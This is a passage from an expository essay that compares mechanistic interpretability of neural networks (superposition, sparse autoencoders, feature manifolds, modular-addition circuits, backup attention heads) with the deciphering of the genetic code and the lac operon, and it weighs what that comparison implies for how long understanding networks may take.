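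| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readings are correct. With two, each appears at half strength, and with all three the information disappears. All three features also affect the first neuron, since none of their directions has a first coordinate of zero. Someone who studied that neuron alone would find that it responds to unrelated things.

This arrangement is useful only if the features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more will be active together on about one input in 3,400, so adding the third feature rarely causes interference. That rises to half of all inputs if each feature is active half the time. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, where many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so any two features can interfere much less than in this example.

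Superposed features interfere with each other when they combine, whereas a ribosome reads UUU as phenylalanine whatever codon comes next.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, researchers might be able to undo it. In the example, the activations of the two neurons alone are not enough to determine which features are active. Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the activations (0.5, 0.87), but so do features 1 and 2 at strength 2 with feature 3 at strength 1. The first combination uses fewer features, so it is more likely to be right if features are usually inactive.

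A sparse autoencoder applies this preference to real activations. It is a small auxiliary network with two steps. For a list of activations x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list f, with one number for the strength of each feature in the dictionary. The function σ keeps these numbers from being negative and leaves most of them at zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise the loss

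L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. S(f) penalises the use of many features, for instance by adding up their strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The autoencoder learns the features without labels, so researchers afterwards look at the texts that activate each feature and try to describe what those texts have in common.

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would give them a set of units that was unique, complete and atomic (no unit could be divided further). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls these canonical units. With such a set, interpretability researchers would have a known list of units, as biochemists had with the 64 codons.

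The rebuilt activations are still far from complete. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. It is also unclear how much better the features are than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits using neurons and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from autoencoders. This means that few neurons matter to a given behaviour, but each of them may still have several meanings.

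### Whether larger dictionaries settle on one inventory

The features depend on the size of the dictionary, which researchers have to choose. In one early case, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Leask and colleagues tested the extent of the problem, mainly with eight dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768. Features that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of activations contained information it had lacked, and those that worsened it duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features generally improved the reconstruction,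 so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

The larger dictionaries had a different fault, which was that many of their features were not atomic. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary to see whether those features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such pieces, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition is rough, since the pieces accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

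The penalty on active features explains why. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one, so training favours the nine even though they add no information. Larger dictionaries have room for more of these combinations.

Codons did not change like this. If a more sensitive binding test had split UUU into several codons and merged others, Nirenberg's group could not have counted how many were left. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. They examined only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

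*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, February 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The paper also used real activations to compare trained autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values. The random versions scored almost as well on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). So finding features that look interpretable is weak evidence that the network uses them.

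In October, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assumed that every text's representation is an exact sum of a few features from one large list. They proved that if the texts include enough combinations of these features, no other list can describe them as efficiently, and a shorter list would need at least twice as many features to describe some texts. They also proved that a dictionary too small for the whole list should still contain the most common features, and that larger dictionaries should contain these plus rarer ones.

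This predicts that features persist as dictionaries grow. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the feature directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, gave an overlap of at most 15%, and usually close to zero.

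They also found that splitting can reverse. A feature for the initial letter *a* got worse in medium-sized dictionaries, as narrower features such as *ab* and *ap* took over, and then recovered in the largest ones. This decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest. Some of the splitting that troubled earlier researchers may therefore come from forcing autoencoders to use too few features at once.

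This is the best evidence so far that networks have a list of units to find, but it falls far short of the codon table. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity, the dot product of directions of length 1, was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions would almost never match this closely, but directions that far apart may still mean different things. Their proof shows that if an exact list exists, it is essentially the only efficient one. Only experiments can show that it exists, and about 30% of the directions failed to persist. Embedding models also don't write text, so the results may not carry over to the inner layers of a chatbot.

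### Quantities on curves

Even a stable list of features might not consist of separate states. The clearest counterexample is a counting task that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues first described in October 2025 (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026). To continue a text with lines of limited width, a language model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit, although it receives only a series of tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

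The researchers found ten features that track how many characters the line already contains. Their ranges overlap, so that one is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, almost all of it within six dimensions. The ten features are like marks along this curve, and the model represents a count between two marks with a mixture of those two features.

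To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers took a 42-character line and replaced the part of the activations that represents the character count with its average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using only six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either sit too close together to tell apart or require very large activations at one end, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and a close match then means that the line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

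Gurnee and colleagues think both descriptions are valid. They used the features to discover the mechanism, and the same features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, though with some splitting. But describing a smooth rotation as interactions between many separate features makes it seem more complicated than it is, which they call a "complexity tax". The geometric description avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that, unlike a character count, nobody knows how to measure.

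Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found curves in the language model Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly too, whereas there are no intermediates between two bases.

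They also showed that autoencoders spread such a curve over many redundant features that make little sense individually. This mixes two ideal solutions, one in which a few features together span the space that contains the curve, and one in which each feature covers one stretch of it. The mixing could explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model disagree, because a circle can be cut into arcs in many equally correct ways. A string of bases could also be divided in several ways, but the cell uses a fixed starting point, so biologists had a right answer to find.

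Peng and colleagues' results don't contradict this. They tested broad and narrow features using initial letters, places and species, which are categories, while the curves represent quantities and cycles. A network could store a fixed set of categories and still represent temperature on a curve.

### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can train a network that is more likely to have discrete units, instead of searching for them in an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers that learned to predict Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections is less able to mix unrelated features.

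They then tested the network on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, replacing each removed part's activation with its average value. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

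The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron becomes active at either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections in the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit. This circuit is about as close to the lac operon as any found in a trained language model. It has a few named parts, and how each acts on the next can be explained briefly.

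Other circuits divided less clearly into discrete units. To close nested lists, a model has to track how deeply the brackets are nested. It represents the depth by the strength of one signal, averaged over all the text so far, so the same depth gives a weaker signal in a longer text. The researchers predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The signal has no discrete states, and its meaning depends on context. Some nodes in the more complex circuits also had several meanings.

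The main disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the researchers have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the method, calls the extra computation "terrible", but notes as a big advantage that the surviving connections include no interference weights, the unwanted links that superposition creates between unrelated features.

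Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple stories and also usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. But some nodes had a different meaning in the full network than in the extracted circuit. One separated questions from statements only after the rest of the network had been cut away. Drori attributes this to the method used to extract the circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.

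Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by setting one weight at a time to zero and leaving the rest of the network in place. They recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from".

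Such rules held up for 15% of the non-zero weights in that model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. The figure was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. Sparse training therefore makes many more weights individually understandable, but most of the non-zero ones still have no short rule. The true share may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and could not express, say, whether a phrase describes a person. However, a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does.

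### Neurons compared with genes

Olah (2021) compares neurons that have several meanings with genes that have several unrelated effects (pleiotropy). The comparison appears in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, an informal note that Olah asks readers to take "with a big grain of salt". Olah suggests only that each field might learn from the other.

A gene with many effects can still have a single function, as the i gene does when it controls three proteins through one repressor. Neuron 4e:55 is harder to explain this way, because researchers looked for something common to the cats and cars it responds to and found nothing. If superposition is the explanation, there is no common feature to find, and studying that neuron alone more closely would not help.

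Olah also compares networks of neurons with networks of genes that switch each other on and off. Biologists simplify gene networks by looking for motifs, which are small recurring patterns of connection. Some of the same motifs occur in image-recognition networks, and one kind, based on symmetry, can make the early circuits as much as 50 times simpler. But many of the biologists' methods assume that very few of the possible connections are present, so researchers can't simply apply them to ordinary neural networks.

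The lac repressor acts on three genes through a few nearby operators, whereas a layer of 1,000 neurons feeds another of the same size through a million weights, most of which are not zero. Keeping one weight in 1,000 would leave each neuron with one connection on average, which is sparse enough for methods like those used on genes. But Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a leading model with so few connections.

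## Whether an experiment on a network can settle how it works

Jacob and Monod worked out how the lac operon is controlled without a complete list of its parts. The right experiment might therefore still show how a network works when its units are less distinct than codons.

### What makes an experiment decisive

An experiment is decisive if rival explanations predict different results and the actual result rules out all but one explanation. Khorana's experiment using RNA with alternating U and C settled whether codons have an odd or even number of bases, because the two possibilities predicted different proteins.

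An experiment can only decide among the explanations it compares, and the true one may not be among them. Those explanations also have to exclude each other, because if two mechanisms can work side by side, evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

### Interventions on a network

Researchers have two main ways to intervene on a network. In ablation, they remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If patching in one component's activation from a prompt about Italy changes the answer to "Rome", that component carries information about the country.

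*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains why such experiments are exact. A network consists of known functions that compute each activation from earlier ones, so a diagram of the computation is also a diagram of causes. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value, and the program recomputes everything downstream. Repeating the intervention on the same input gives the same result, apart from rounding errors.

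Interventions on a network are also easy to run in large numbers. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports results for all 16,384 combinations of 14 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. A geneticist would have had to breed a separate strain for each combination.

The intervention is exact whatever the experimenter puts in a component's place, but its meaning depends on that choice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results when they set activations to zero, perhaps because later components rely on the average value. They instead used averages from similar sentences that lacked the information they wanted to remove.

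### A network that adds modulo 113

The closest match to the codon table is a small network that does addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. The network first memorised those sums, and it answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

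Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. To add two angles, the network uses a trigonometric identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

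score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over several frequencies k. For the right answer every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine has its maximum value of 1.

An example with a smaller modulus shows why the sum is needed. The problem is 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and the frequencies are 1 and 2.

| Possible answer c | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
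| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With the frequency k = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. A second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on the other. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency always leaves some wrong answer with a cosine of 0.998, so the network needs several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

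Several tests supported the explanation. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with one frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

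The explanation also let the researchers measure how well the five frequencies worked on their own during training. They found that the network built this mechanism well before it began to answer unseen sums correctly, which accuracy alone had not shown. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost what it had memorised.

This is about as complete as an explanation of a trained network gets. But the tests compared it only with memorisation and other frequencies, not with a different algorithm that uses the same circles.

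### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such an algorithm within months. They called the method above the Clock, because adding angles is how people add hours. In the rival method, which they called the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line, or slice, the average is on. The scores then have an extra factor:

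score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the positions of 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do those of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network can make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

The two algorithms therefore make different predictions. Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on two networks that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention was fixed to be the same for every input.

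| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the right answer's score depend on a − b? | no | yes | only slightly | strongly |
| Do small changes to the two inputs affect the scores alike? | no | yes | no (similarity 0.33) | yes (similarity 0.99) |

When the researchers isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This experiment comes close to deciding between the two formulas. The researchers also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others that used neither method.

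McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two are versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and together they leave only one. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. They predicted from their theory that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments supported this.

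In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together and found that, in both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what the Pizza's averaging produces. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

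That may not settle the question. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of Zhong and colleagues' measures to networks that add modulo 31, and the results were all between 0.976 and 0.990, at the Clock end of the scale. The measure is based on a network's output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined neurons, so the two results can both be correct. Researchers still disagree about how to describe one of the simplest networks they have studied, although they agree about the circles and the frequencies.

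For modular multiplication, researchers' hypotheses did not include the right one. Networks learn this task too, but they seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the wrong choice of mathematics. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, which no experiment on the old description would have suggested, the network uses only a few frequencies, as networks do for addition.

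Similar circles exist in at least one much larger model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The model uses one mechanism, with circles of periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, both to add ordinary numbers and to work out which month is six months after August.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

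In the modular addition dispute, researchers found rival explanations one at a time. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) instead studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation, and counted how many passed the field's usual tests. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

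They first looked for circuits that still give the right answer when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

A neuron can have several interpretations as a logic gate because a gate has only two outputs, while the neuron's activation can take many values, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as 1. Suppose the activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is 0.2 and AND if it is 0.6.

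They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and there are 56 such formulas of limited length. The researchers tested two of them by patching activations from one input into another and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches between a formula and the neurons, including some for each formula.

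The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because this left it less spare capacity.

These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem. Circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately, and a circuit can pass even if it leaves out neurons that affect the full network's output. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require researchers to justify whatever they leave out. But they found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

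They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible, and physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions. That is a fair answer for engineering, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether a network worked out an answer or only recalled it, since the explanations that pass the tests may differ on that point.

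Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different components could be functionally interchangeable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, the variety matters less than it seems. Two months later, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when analysing a circuit and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

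*Same behavior, different mechanism* examined 30 networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Biochemists could combine results from different organisms because nearly all organisms share one genetic code. Interpretability researchers cannot assume that two networks with the same behaviour share a mechanism, even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

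### When other components take over

Ablation seems to offer a simple test of what a component does, much as a mutation does for a gene. Wang and colleagues found a complication in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They studied how it completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. One example mentions that Mary and John visited a shop, then ends with "John gave a drink to". In such sentences, the model scores the right name, here Mary, above the other more than 99% of the time.

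They traced this to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice. Others pass this information to three "name mover" heads, which attend to Mary instead of John and copy her name to the output. The researchers found the connections by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another.

The name movers should then have been essential. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three, Mary's lead over John in the scores fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had compensated for the loss.

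They suspected that this compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the compensation for single attention heads across ordinary text and found it common in later layers but imperfect.

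Ablating a component may have little effect because other components compensate for it, so a small effect does not prove that the component is unimportant. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the lac operon, where each of the two extra operators can largely substitute for the other. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that single ablations and other measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. They instead measured each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, and looked for heads whose effect grew. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

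It remained unclear what a backup does before anything is removed. It might be inactive until the main component fails, or it might always counteract the main component and stop when that component is removed. A single ablation gives the same result in both cases. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguished them by weakening the main signal in steps. A backup that switches on should not change until the signal falls below some level, while one that always counteracts the main component should change in proportion to the signal.

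They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 responded linearly to its strength, and most of these opposed it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted those at two others fairly accurately. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the circuit for names also consistently opposed the main signal. They could estimate which components would respond most strongly from the weights alone.

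This is a good example of an experiment designed to separate two explanations that earlier experiments did not distinguish. But it covers two narrow tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. If their conclusion is right, it is misleading to call the backups dormant, as Gong and colleagues do.

Wang and colleagues' explanation was useful despite the backups. It implied that the model would make more errors if Mary's name also appeared twice. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, but adding a similar sentence about John did not raise it. However, the circuit failed their strictest test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. For some combinations of heads, the two results differed by as much as 87% of the model's normal lead for Mary.

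### Tracing one answer through a large model

Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a model with billions of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" in a prompt to the answer "Austin", instead used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others, and how strongly, on a single prompt. The researchers build each graph from a more readable substitute for the model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model until they test it on that model.

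Swapping the model's Texas features for California ones tested clear rival explanations against each other. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should have made no difference. The answer changed to Sacramento, so memorisation alone cannot explain the result.

But the shortcut they also found suggests that the model recalls the answer and works it out at the same time, so the two explanations are compatible. The networks that Zhong and colleagues found to run several algorithms in parallel raise the same difficulty. It may be common, because training does not favour a single mechanism when two together predict better.

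The researchers judged their graphs informative for about a quarter of prompts, but this does not mean they explained a quarter of the model. Each graph covers one prompt, and someone has to interpret and test it. By comparison, a biochemist who had matched UUU to phenylalanine could apply the result to every gene in the bacterium.

### Whether biology's experiments were cleaner

The biological experiments were less conclusive than they now appear. Losick found that one of the famous triple mutants was not evidence for triplets. The mating experiment could not exclude every version of the internal inducer model. For about five years after 1961, all the crosses fitted both a version of the operon model in which the repressor binds to DNA and one in which it binds to messenger RNA. Méloux and colleagues would call this a failure of identifiability.

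Biologists resolved this difficulty by finding new kinds of evidence. Gilbert and Müller-Hill, for example, isolated the repressor and could then test directly what it binds to. Researchers trusted the codon table because the binding test, the repeating messages and the genetics of stop codons agreed. Each conclusion rested on a series of experiments, though in hindsight it is easy to call one of them decisive.

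Compiling the codon table also required less than interpretability does. The table records which output goes with which input, so once biochemists had a test, they could try all 64 codons without understanding how a ribosome works. Anyone can make the equivalent table for the network that adds modulo 113 by running it on all 12,769 sums. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how the network gets from input to output, so the operon is the fairer comparison.

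Network researchers have better interventions than Jacob and Monod had, and they can combine different kinds of evidence, as Ahmad and colleagues did with ablations and weights. However, they have no equivalent of isolating the repressor, because they can already see every part of the network. The two versions of the operon model disagreed on a physical question, whether a particular molecule binds to DNA. But the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is partly about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms, and another experiment cannot settle that until researchers agree on a standard.

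## From two fast cases to a forecast for interpretability

Even if trained networks closely resembled the genetic code and the lac operon, people might not understand the networks within years. Several writers have compared interpretability with biology, but they reach very different conclusions and mostly say little about how long understanding would take.

### Writers who reason from biology to networks

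An appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives reasons to expect that people will understand whole networks. Neither training nor natural selection favors systems that are easy to understand, but constraints help in both cases. An organism has limited energy and space and must build everything from the same few kinds of molecule, so certain patterns recur. A network has a limited number of parameters and can use only the operations its design allows. The appendix adds that biologists kept studying cells, genes and brains, which must once have looked just as incomprehensible.

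The appendix concludes that people can fully interpret networks, but only with an effort comparable to that of molecular biology, genetics and neuroscience as a whole, which have taken far more than thirteen years. Experiments on networks are faster and more exact, so the same amount of work might take less time, but the appendix doesn't estimate how much less.

John Wentworth used to think that neither organisms nor neural networks had any structure people should expect to understand. A 2019 *Book Review* of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits explains why Wentworth changed his mind. Alon used a map of gene regulation in *E. coli* with 424 nodes and 519 connections. If the connections were random, about one regulator would control its own gene, but 40 do. The map also has 42 cases in which one regulator controls a second and both control a third gene, while chance would produce about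 two. Alon also shows that only a few designs can do certain jobs reliably, such as passing on a signal when the number of receptors varies, and that cells use those designs.

The review mentions the lactose genes only in passing, as an example of genes that a bacterium uses when it needs them. Wentworth argues that evolved systems contain structure people can understand, but the argument is not about how soon they can find it.

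One reader objected that textbooks mostly describe mechanisms that biologists already understand, so they can't show how much of a cell is understandable. Another pointed out that Alon's map has the same problem, because complicated connections are harder to detect than simple ones. This is a serious objection, since the regulation of more than half of the genes in *E. coli* has not been described. Wentworth replied that people can prove a system is understandable by understanding it, but can never be sure that a system isn't. That is a good reason to keep studying a system, but it doesn't help predict when people will understand it.

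*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, also takes biology as the best guide to large networks, but is pessimistic. It argues that many biological systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do without letting them run. An ecologist cannot calculate the spread of an invasive species the way an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years. If an advanced AI acting in the world is also irreducible, a map of its circuits would not show what it will do in new conditions. The essay cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, which almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted.

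The essay attributes the project's failure to irreducibility, but Peter Dayan, the neuroscientist it quotes, objected that such a large simulation was premature, which is a different complaint. The genetic code also shows that parts of an unpredictable system can be predictable, since nobody needs to predict everything a bacterium will do to use the codon table. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about the chess program AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who roughly knew how it worked could predict that it would win. The essay itself accepts that simple models can make reliable predictions of limited scope.

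In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He likens training a network to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, but bases his forecast on recent progress with features and circuits, not on the history of biology.

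*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes interpretability as the biology of deep learning and a hoped-for mathematical theory of training as its physics. It notes that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. It predicts that researchers will answer ten open questions about training within the next decade, but that building up to large language models will take considerable time.

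None of these works bases a timeline on the genetic code or the lac operon. Someone who expects neural networks to be deciphered quickly because those two problems were solved quickly is making a stronger claim than any of these works makes.

### Choosing problems that biologists solved

The objection to Alon's textbook also applies to the genetic code and the lac operon. People cite them because biologists solved them, and unsolved problems rarely become famous for how long they have taken.

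A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose biologists start work on 100 problems in the same year and have a 2% chance of solving each one in any given year. The average problem then takes 1/0.02 = 50 years. After 20 years they will have solved about

100 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 33

of the problems, in an average of 9.8 years each. A historian who looked only at the successes would conclude that such problems take ten years, a fifth of the true figure.

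The historian can correct the estimate by also counting the time spent on the failures. The 33 solved problems took 33 × 9.8 ≈ 323 years, and the 67 unsolved ones have taken 67 × 20 = 1,340 years so far. Dividing the total of 1,663 years by the 33 solutions again gives about 50 years.

The code took 13 years and the logic of the lac operon 21, an average of 17. If the sample also includes protein folding, at 63 years, and the regulation of animal genes, at 65 years and still unfinished, the same method gives

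(13 + 21 + 63 + 65) / 3 = 54 years.

This is not a good forecast for interpretability either. The last two problems are in the sample because they were slow, and the method assumes that all the problems were equally hard, which they plainly were not. But adding those two cases tripled the estimate, so the original estimate was not very reliable.

A defender of the analogy can reasonably reply that if networks have the properties that made the code easy to decipher, they belong with the fast problems, however many slow ones there are. The forecast then depends entirely on that resemblance, which is uncertain because researchers have no agreed list of a network's units and several mechanisms may produce the same answer.

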